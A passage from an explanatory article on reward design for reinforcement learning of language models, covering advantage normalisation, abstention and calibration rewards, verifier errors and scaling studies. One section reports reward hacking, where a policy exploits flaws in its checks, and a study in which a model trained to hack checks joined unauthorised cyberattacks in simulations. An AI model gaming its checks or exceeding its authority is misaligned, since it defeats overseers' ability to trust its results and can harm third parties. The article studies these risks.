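With α and β at 0.05, failures receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes between 0.95 and 1.05. No failure can outscore a pass, and groups in which every response passes or every response fails now provide a signal.

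The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems of each kind, or 1,000 of each for the mixed set. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems | Benchmarks | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
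| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

With a weaker 8B model, HERO also beat the better of the two alternatives by 2.0 to 5.6 points in the same six comparisons. The ablations used the 4B model and easily checked training problems. Adding the verifier's mark to the reward model's score, with any of three weightings, reached at most 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks and 61.4% on the 250 hard-to-check problems of HardVerify-Math, while HERO scored 62.0% and 73.2%. Grading the failures while leaving every pass at 1 raised the two scores from 59.4% to 61.4% and from 62.2% to 68.4%. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference to HERO, which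 then scored 62.8% and 71.4%.

The narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In a group of eight failures with evenly spread scores, GRPO's division gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, whether α is 0.05 or 0.5. The reward model therefore has its full influence when the verifier cannot separate the attempts. Tao and colleagues found that the reward model usually ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but this does not show how well it ranks wrong answers against each other.

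HERO also multiplies a group's rewards by a weight of up to 3 when the reward model's scores vary widely. Adding this weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked benchmarks and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. But the usual division by the group's standard deviation would cancel any factor shared by the whole group, as Tan and colleagues found with their video questions. Unless the software dropped the division or applied the weight afterwards, the gains must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

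### Which scale is enough?

Dropping the division is enough when a point of reward means the same on every prompt, as it roughly does for the share of tests passed. Small differences in reward then stay small. Dropping it also helps when scores are noisy. If a group's answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division scales that spread up to match every other group's. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

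*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a reward model's scores for open-ended writing. Dropping the division raised an 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. With pass-fail rewards on mathematics, the division made little difference.

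Dividing every group by a fixed number, such as 0.3, has the same effect as changing the learning rate. With several rewards, though, using a separate constant for each sets their relative weights. In the tool-calling experiment, dividing the correctness reward by 6 would have given it the same range as the format reward. This works if the developer knows the ranges beforehand and the attempts' scores vary across them.

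A batch-wide standard deviation suits a reward whose scale is unknown or drifts during training, as a reward model's scores can. It preserves the relative size of reward gaps in different groups. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the fractional reward kept improving with a batch-wide standard deviation, but their 2B model did better with per-group standard deviations under both kinds of reward. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* proposes a compromise in which prompts of similar difficulty share a standard deviation.

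Batch-wide scaling fails when the whole batch resembles the opening example, with every answer correct and only the length penalty varying. The batch's standard deviation is then tiny too, and dividing by it enlarges the penalty just as GRPO does. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for the divisor or by using a fixed scale.

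## What else does a pass-fail reward teach a model?

A pass-fail reward reinforces every attempt that the verifier accepts, including lucky guesses and wrong answers that the verifier fails to detect. It also gives all failures the same reward, so it penalises a confident falsehood no more than an honest "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a policy has a probability p of answering a question correctly. With rewards of 1 and 0, answering earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better than abstaining on average whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for any beliefs about which answer is right. It also examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

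A penalty c for wrong answers changes the calculation. Answering now earns

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes abstaining better when the chance of being right is below 50%. A penalty of 3 moves that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%. The paper recommends stating the threshold in each question, so that a single model can be cautious or bold as the task requires.

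### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

With GRPO, lowering the reward for every failure from 0 to −1 does nothing, because normalisation cancels the change. "I don't know" still gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, so abstaining needs a third value. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a two-valued reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-valued one that gives 0 for abstaining. These are the resulting advantages in groups of eight with two abstentions each:

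| Attempt | Two values, 2 right and 4 wrong | Three values, 2 right and 4 wrong | Three values, 4 right and 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.51 |

The three-valued reward makes abstaining more likely on questions where wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely on the rest.

Wei and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and averaged the results over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The responses missing from each total are abstentions.

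| Model | Right, before training | Right, two values | Right, three values | Wrong, before training | Wrong, two values | Wrong, three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
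| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% |

The two-valued reward nearly eliminated abstentions. The three-valued reward cut errors by far more than it cut right answers, but accuracy still fell by 6 to 10 points, so the models sometimes abstained on questions they could have answered.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models on three benchmarks and found that the reasoning models made false statements at much higher rates than the ordinary ones. But in four of the pairs, the reasoning model had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 through supervised training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone of its reward. The runs by Wei and colleagues are better evidence. In those runs, the two-valued reward raised the error rate in three of the four settings and lowered it in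 the fourth.

### When the policy stops answering

The reward for abstaining can be hard to tune. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied it on medical multiple-choice questions. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model almost never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the untrained model hardly ever wrote "I don't know", so training had few such answers to reinforce.

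*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer make answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%. It proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 when all attempts to answer fail, to 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, where answering and abstaining both have an expected reward of 0, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

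*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-valued reward caused excessive abstention early in training. A model may never recover from this, because a group in which every attempt abstains provides no signal.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse on factual questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of questions it could usually answer and questions it usually could not, with a penalty large enough that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The model uses the same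 parameters for both kinds of question, so learning not to answer the hard ones had also taught it not to answer the easy ones.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. If the policy answers with probability σ(v), where v is an adjustable score and σ is the logistic function, the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty with respect to v contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This factor approaches zero as the policy stops answering, so the reward signal and the penalty's pull towards the original model both weaken. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

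GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. A developer who sets the penalty to 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident gets a threshold of 50% instead.

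### Rewarding accurate confidence

The remedy that Che and colleagues recommend is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. Whoever uses the model can then discard answers below a chosen confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already built a training method on this idea, called RLCR. It subtracts a Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence, from the pass-fail mark R:

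$$R - (q - R)^2,$$

where q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The first term grows with accuracy, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.25 on average if the model states 50% confidence, but only 0.09 if it states 90%.

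The Brier score would not work alone. When the model's confidence is accurate, the average penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is correct. This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model could earn the maximum reward by giving nonsense with 0% confidence. Adding the pass-fail mark removes that incentive, but only because the Brier score is bounded. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

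Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
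| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, pass-fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, pass-fail | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After pass-fail training, the calibration error almost exactly equalled the share of wrong answers, which is the error a model would get by always giving 100% confidence. RLCR removed most of this error with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the pass-fail model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A second model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on the training tasks, with errors of 0.07 and 0.10, but less well on other tasks. Using it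 also doubles the number of large models to run.

Under RLCR, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward doesn't favour right answers on questions where the model states no confidence. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the share of questions on which their 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added layer, so the result may not apply to confidence stated in words.

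### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the marks themselves have been correct. Let u be the probability that an attempt is really correct, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, and m the share of right answers that it fails. The pass rate is then

$$p = (1-m)\,u + f\,(1-u) = f + (1-f-m)\,u.$$

If f and m are constant, the gradient of the pass rate is the gradient of the true accuracy multiplied by

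$$J = 1 - f - m.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor and notes that subtracting the group mean removes the constant f. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. Dr. GRPO still increases true accuracy, but its updates are 70% as large. If J is zero, the marks carry no information about which answers are right. If J is negative, the verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises developers that more compute helps when J is positive but cannot fix the problem otherwise.

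Training can push a model towards correct answers even when most of the attempts that pass are wrong. With the same error rates and a policy that is correct 2% of the time, 86% of passing attempts are wrong. But the average advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is +0.69 for a correct attempt and −0.01 for a wrong one.

According to *Rate or Fate?*, false passes often do more damage than false failures at the same J. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the marks may be one reason. The table shows the large-group difficulty weight on true accuracy, which is J divided by that standard deviation.

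| Verifier | Correct 2% of the time | Correct 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Fails 30% of right answers | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Passes 30% of wrong answers | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On a hard prompt, false passes make the rewards vary far more. GRPO therefore divides by a larger standard deviation, and the prompt loses most of the extra weight that normalisation would otherwise give it.

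An imperfect judge can therefore be useful. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small model to choose among given options, and it was right on 72% of test decisions. Training another model with these judgements as the only reward raised that model's share of correct answers from 37.0% to 52.1%.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that f and m stay constant. If the verifier accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to give it more often, which raises f. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested for this effect using software tests that were naturally too lenient. The share of false passes did not grow in any of the three model families, and it fell in one. Yet in one run that looked harmless on average, almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

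### Why random rewards can help

If the verifier passed or failed answers at random, J would be zero and the first update would be zero on average. Yet Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that training with random rewards improved some models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) review three explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Repeated updates with random advantages could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Other researchers dispute this and argue that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. A third group attributes the effect to contamination, arguing that the model had already seen the test problems during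 pretraining.

Mao and colleagues tested these accounts on newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out contamination as the full explanation. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after the start of training on selected, task-focused text. They then trained both checkpoints on identical attempts with identical random marks, 16 times for each combination:

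| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the gain depends on what the model already knows as well as on the quality of the attempts. The prompt also matters. Another checkpoint, starting at 20.5%, reached up to 68.5% after training on meaningless strings of tokens that followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

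The best runs overstate the effect, because picking the best of 16 by test score uses the information about correctness that the rewards lacked. The average gains are smaller but still need explaining. They may arise partly because a model starting at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so undirected changes can raise the average.

Early in pretraining, OLMo-2 barely improved even with correct rewards. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards produced large gains only after the switch to task-focused text. A developer who sees a model improve under a new reward therefore needs to compare it with a run that uses random rewards before crediting the new reward.

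### Right answers from faulty reasoning

If the goal is sound reasoning, a verifier that checks only final answers also makes false passes, because it passes responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. J is then the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning minus the chance after faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO with large groups favours sound reasoning on average whenever J is positive. They call this condition logical coherence and accept that it can fail, for instance when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer.

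Their own training run, a reproduction of DAPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, supports both halves of that statement. The same 8B model as in their pass@k tests graded the reasoning, and the share of passing attempts with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onwards. After 180 steps, the policy passed most of the easier training questions nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its answers still contained faulty reasoning. On the hard questions, right answers increased faster than the share of them with sound reasoning.

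Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two tasks in which a program can check more than the final answer. One is to find the largest set of non-overlapping activities, and the other is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. Each problem has a single best solution, and the reward depended only on the solution's size. The researchers sampled 256 attempts per problem and took the most common response.

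After training on the scheduling task, the model's most common size was correct for 68% of problems, up from about 24%, and its most common list of activities was correct for 34%, up from 0.4%. On the subsequence task, the sizes improved but the lists did not, and the model soon stopped writing out any reasoning. Simple statistics of the input, such as its length and the number of increases, explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the untrained model's. The trained model had apparently learned to estimate the size without finding the subsequence.

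A small whole number is easy to guess, which keeps J low. When Alam and Rastogi gave a pass-fail reward for only the exact list, the share of problems where the model's most common list was correct reached 72% and 42%. The written steps were still unreliable. The scheduling method starts by sorting activities by finishing time, and the model often wrote out a "sorted" list, but only about 2% of these lists were in the right order.

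Another approach is to grade individual sentences. Li and Ng check each sentence against reference documents and reverse the advantage for sentences that conflict with them, so a false sentence in a passing answer becomes less likely. They report fewer false statements and better mathematical reasoning.

### Passing by defeating the check

In reward hacking, the policy gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Training encourages this most on hard tasks. Suppose honest work on a task passes 5% of the time, an exploit always passes, and the policy tries the exploit in 1% of attempts. The overall pass rate is 5.95%, and 83% of the passes are honest. Yet subtracting the mean reward gives the exploit an advantage of +0.94 and the average honest attempt −0.01, so training moves the policy towards the exploit. If honest work passed 95% of the time, the exploit's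 advantage would be only +0.05. GRPO and MaxRL then divide the advantage, which strengthens the effect by making the advantage of a rare pass larger. If a faulty task has no honest solution, only exploits are rewarded.

A habit of exploiting checks may spread beyond the training tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers trained to exploit its checks. In simulations of recent security incidents, it took part in unauthorised cyberattacks every time, while the checkpoint without that training never did. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of the problem. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Because they set out to produce a reward hacker, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

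*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a case in which the exploit did not carry over. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited the flaw almost every time during training, when each prompt included an extra sentence pointing towards it. The exploit nearly disappeared when the researchers removed that sentence at test time. This method, called inoculation prompting, seems to tie the behaviour to the prompt. The researchers measured only the exploit itself, so the result does not conflict with the wider misbehaviour seen in Hacker-Opus.

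Anthropic states in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and is repairing or removing training tasks that encourage it. Anthropic also warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

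## How much do these choices matter in practice?

Most experiments so far have changed one thing in one setting and found differences of a few points. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied many choices within a single setup, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the divisor and the averaging rule hardly changed how good the model eventually became.

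### Final level and speed

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and rewards of +1 and −1. To separate a run's final level from its speed, they fitted the test pass rate R to a curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the curve reaches half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 percentage points either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise.

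The first round of experiments, at about 4,000 GPU-hours per run, compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's, and not dividing them at all. All three performed similarly, but the batch version was marginally better and was kept. Among the averaging rules, giving equal weight to all tokens in a prompt's group had the highest performance ceiling.

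They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Going back to dividing by the group's standard deviation, or to per-answer averaging, left the ceiling within the 2-point margin. They tested training without any division only in the shorter round. ScaleRL stops using each prompt once its pass rate reaches 90%, which removes many of the easy prompts that GRPO's division would give more weight.

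Other changes moved the ceiling further:

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768, 16 attempts per prompt | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Same batch size, 8 attempts per prompt | 58.5% | 2,542 |
| Same batch size, 32 attempts per prompt | 59.5% | 2,936 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

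The larger batch has a higher ceiling but takes much longer to approach it. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made 70% of its eventual gain, and the run with the larger batch only 15%. A developer who stopped both runs at that point would pick the standard one, despite its lower ceiling.

### Larger effects from the probability ratio

In the first round, changes to the probability ratio in the loss mattered more than changes to the advantage. The sampling software and the training software calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The CISPO loss, which caps the ratio but keeps every token in the update, also reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss.

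Both changes mattered less in the finished recipe. Reverting either one left the 8B model's ceiling within the margin, and going back to DAPO's loss mainly reduced the exponent B, from 2.01 to 1.77. A choice that looks decisive in an unstable recipe can therefore look minor in a stable one. Khatri and colleagues still list the loss function and the numerical precision in their conference slides as the two choices that raise the ceiling.

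Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba also found the ratio important in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025). They used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient that corrected for the mismatch was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, stable training needed both clipping and a technique that holds fixed which sub-networks process each token. Once training was stable, models that had received different supervised training beforehand reached similar final scores.

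### Easy and hard training problems

The divisor seemed to matter in experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight attempts at each. The published configuration runs for 500 steps with a single seed, and most results are smoothed curves on six benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are compared with chance variation.

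Removing the standard deviation from whole-batch normalisation made training more stable and effective on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. This may be because, on easy problems, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates more as the policy has fewer mistakes left to correct. When the policy passes half of all its attempts, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. At a pass rate of 95% it multiplies them by 4.6, and at 99% by 10.

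Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's, subtracting the group's mean in every run. The batch's worked better for both untuned models. They attribute this to smaller updates, because the batch's standard deviation also includes the differences between prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 10% and the other half 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3 within each large group but 0.5 over the batch, which makes the advantages 40% smaller. If that explanation is right, a lower learning rate might have helped the runs that used the group's standard deviation just as much.

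They report that whole-batch normalisation gave steadier improvement with a larger reward scale. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation cancels the scale. If the software followed the published formula, those runs were repeats of one experiment, and the differences between them show how much results vary by chance.

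The best averaging rule depended on the starting model. Weighting every token equally helped the untuned 8B model, especially on hard problems, while the version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned usually did better with per-answer averaging. The fine-tuned models gained only about 2 points from reinforcement learning, which leaves little room for differences between techniques.

### Eighty steps with a small model

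Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran similar tests with much less compute, about 100 GPU-hours in total. Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K's word problems, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts at each. The table gives accuracy after 80 steps, measured with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Where there are two numbers, they come from two seeds.

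| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 52.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 52.9%, 54.4% |
| GRPO, learning rate at 30% of the standard | 45.4% |
| GRPO, learning rate three times the standard | 37.2% |
| 32 updates per batch, with clipping | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| 32 updates per batch, unclipped ratio | 48.0%, 46.3% |
| GRPO, prompt with only the question | 8.9%, 1.3% |

The prompt mattered most. With the standard prompt, which includes three worked examples, the untrained model answered 18.3% of questions correctly when sampling. With the same template but no examples, it answered 0.08% correctly. About 80% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure at the higher accuracy, but only 0.6% do at the lower, and no choice of divisor can make up for that difference.

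Hou tested four variants of GRPO: one that replaces per-answer length division with a constant, Dr. GRPO, one without a baseline, and MaxRL. Their accuracies, averaged over two seeds, ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO scored highest, but it beat standard GRPO by only 3 questions out of 1,024 with one seed and 18 with the other. Standard GRPO was run only once in this comparison, and if the two methods were equally good, that run would still score below both Dr. GRPO runs a third of the time. Accuracy also varies within a run. In a longer GRPO run, it peaked at 55.3% after 150 steps and was 3.3 points lower after 200.

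These experiments can reveal large effects, such as those of the prompt and the learning rate, and they make a large short-term advantage for any of the four variants unlikely. They cannot rank methods that differ by a point or two, or show what happens with longer training. Eighty steps cover only 2,560 questions, less than half the training set, whereas MaxRL needed about 30 passes over GSM8K to overtake GRPO in the experiment described earlier.

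Hou also changed the verifier. When it checked only the format of an answer, training produced 16% to 30% of the usual gain. When it reversed a random 10% of marks, training kept 91% of the gain with one seed and 106% with the other, although the formula for verifier errors implies that such reversals weaken the average signal by 20%. The optimiser's own rescaling is a better explanation for this than Hou's, which is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the loss exactly. The marks are still 0 or 1 after the reversals, so their standard deviation does not shrink by 20%.

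### What developers have published

Developers have not settled on one divisor. While developing its reasoning model, Mistral compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update), and not dividing at all. *Magistral*, its 2025 report, describes no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how much longer answers became. Mistral still chose the minibatch version, to avoid giving extra weight to easy and hard questions.

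*CUA-Gym* (2026), on training agents to operate computers, gives a different reason for dropping the division by the standard deviation. Its graded reward already runs from 0 to 1, and dividing would amplify noise in groups whose attempts score nearly alike.

| Recipe | Divisor | Other published details |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Zero) | Group's standard deviation | Rules check the answer and its format; 16 attempts per prompt |
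| DAPO | Group's standard deviation | Equal weight for every token; replaces unanimous groups |
| GLM-5, mathematics, science and code | Group's standard deviation | Pass-fail rewards; 32 attempts per prompt |
| GLM-5, agent tasks | None | Covers software and web-search tasks |
| *Magistral* | Minibatch's standard deviation | Three divisors gave similar results |
| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | Batch's standard deviation | Equal weight for tokens within a prompt's group; drops unanimous groups |
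| Aryabhata 2 | None | No KL penalty |
| *CUA-Gym* | None | Graded rewards; 16 attempts per prompt |
| Qwen research baseline (Zheng, Lin and colleagues) | None | Adds up token losses without dividing by length |

A method's name does not always show whether it divides by the standard deviation. Zheng, Lin and colleagues cite GRPO's paper for their "group-normalization", but only subtract the mean. DeepSeek's model card for V4 names GRPO as the method for its specialist models, but that alone doesn't show whether the training included this division.

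Two more recipes come from secondary sources. Khatri and colleagues report that MiniMax-M1's training used CISPO and 32-bit numbers in the final layer, weighted all tokens within a prompt's group equally, and dropped groups whose attempts all passed or all failed. According to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects review, *Recent reasoning research*, Moonshot AI chose problems for Kimi k1.5 by estimating each one's difficulty from ten attempts and excluding multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, which a model can pass with faulty reasoning.

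### Removing a divisor changes the step size

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation shifts the balance between prompts. In groups of eight, it also shrinks every update to between a third and a half of its size. With plain gradient ascent, this is like lowering the learning rate by the same factor.

The Adam optimiser rescales its own steps, so multiplying all advantages by a constant doesn't change the update. Hou's results are consistent with this. Cutting the learning rate to 30% of its original value lowered performance by 7 points, but Dr. GRPO did no worse than GRPO even though its advantages were only a third to a half as large.

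Adam cannot fully cancel a factor that changes during a run, because its averages often cover hundreds of steps. Suppose the typical mixed group goes from four passes in eight to seven in eight. Until Adam's averages adjust, GRPO's steps shrink to 66% of their earlier size and Dr. GRPO's to 44%. Removing the divisor, as Dr. GRPO does, therefore acts like a faster decay in the learning rate. It also makes a KL penalty two to three times stronger relative to the reward, which Adam doesn't correct.

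Dividing advantages by their standard deviation can add noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a standard deviation calculated over a small minibatch varies by chance, so the size of the updates varies too.

Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, changed the step size almost directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with hyperparameters chosen for GRPO and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Their method scored 43.9% without dividing by the group's standard deviation and 45.3% with it. When they instead multiplied each batch's update by the total number of samples divided by the number in mixed groups, the score rose to 47.8%. This factor ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 and was the same for every prompt in a batch, so it did not change the balance between prompts.

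These results are weak evidence that the length of the steps mattered more than the weight on hard and easy prompts, because the differences depend on a few problems. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, and six extra correct answers on these two benchmarks account for 3.3 of the 3.9 points gained. Three AMC problems account for the whole lead of division over no division.

### Why the findings conflict

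Lambert suggests as a rule of thumb for such papers that if a new method doesn't beat its baseline by roughly a factor of two, the gain probably comes from tuning or some other uncontrolled difference. No method can double a score of 60%, so it is more practical to compare the gain with the spread between repeated runs. By that test, many of the disagreements over divisors are too small to need an explanation. The larger ones have several likely causes.

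How much the choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO matters depends partly on the mix of prompts. If a developer keeps only prompts with pass rates between 30% and 70%, GRPO's large-group difficulty weight varies by 9%, and the two methods are nearly the same. With pass rates from 5% to 50%, the weight varies by a factor of 2.3. The starting model also matters because it determines the pass rates, as in the 7B comparison by Ge and colleagues.

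The length of a training run can reverse a result. Mistral found that batch size had little effect on the training reward of a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches gave a higher performance ceiling, but only after far more compute than most studies use.

Learning rates also affect these comparisons. Hou and Chu and colleagues used one learning rate for all their variants, so a variant may have lost only because the rate suited another one. This objection applies less to Ge and colleagues' 1.5B result, which favoured division even though their rate suited training without it. Ideally, a study would tune the rate separately for each method and repeat the best setting with several seeds.

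The studies in this section mostly measure single-attempt accuracy, so they could miss a difference like MaxRL's advantage over GRPO in pass@k at high k.
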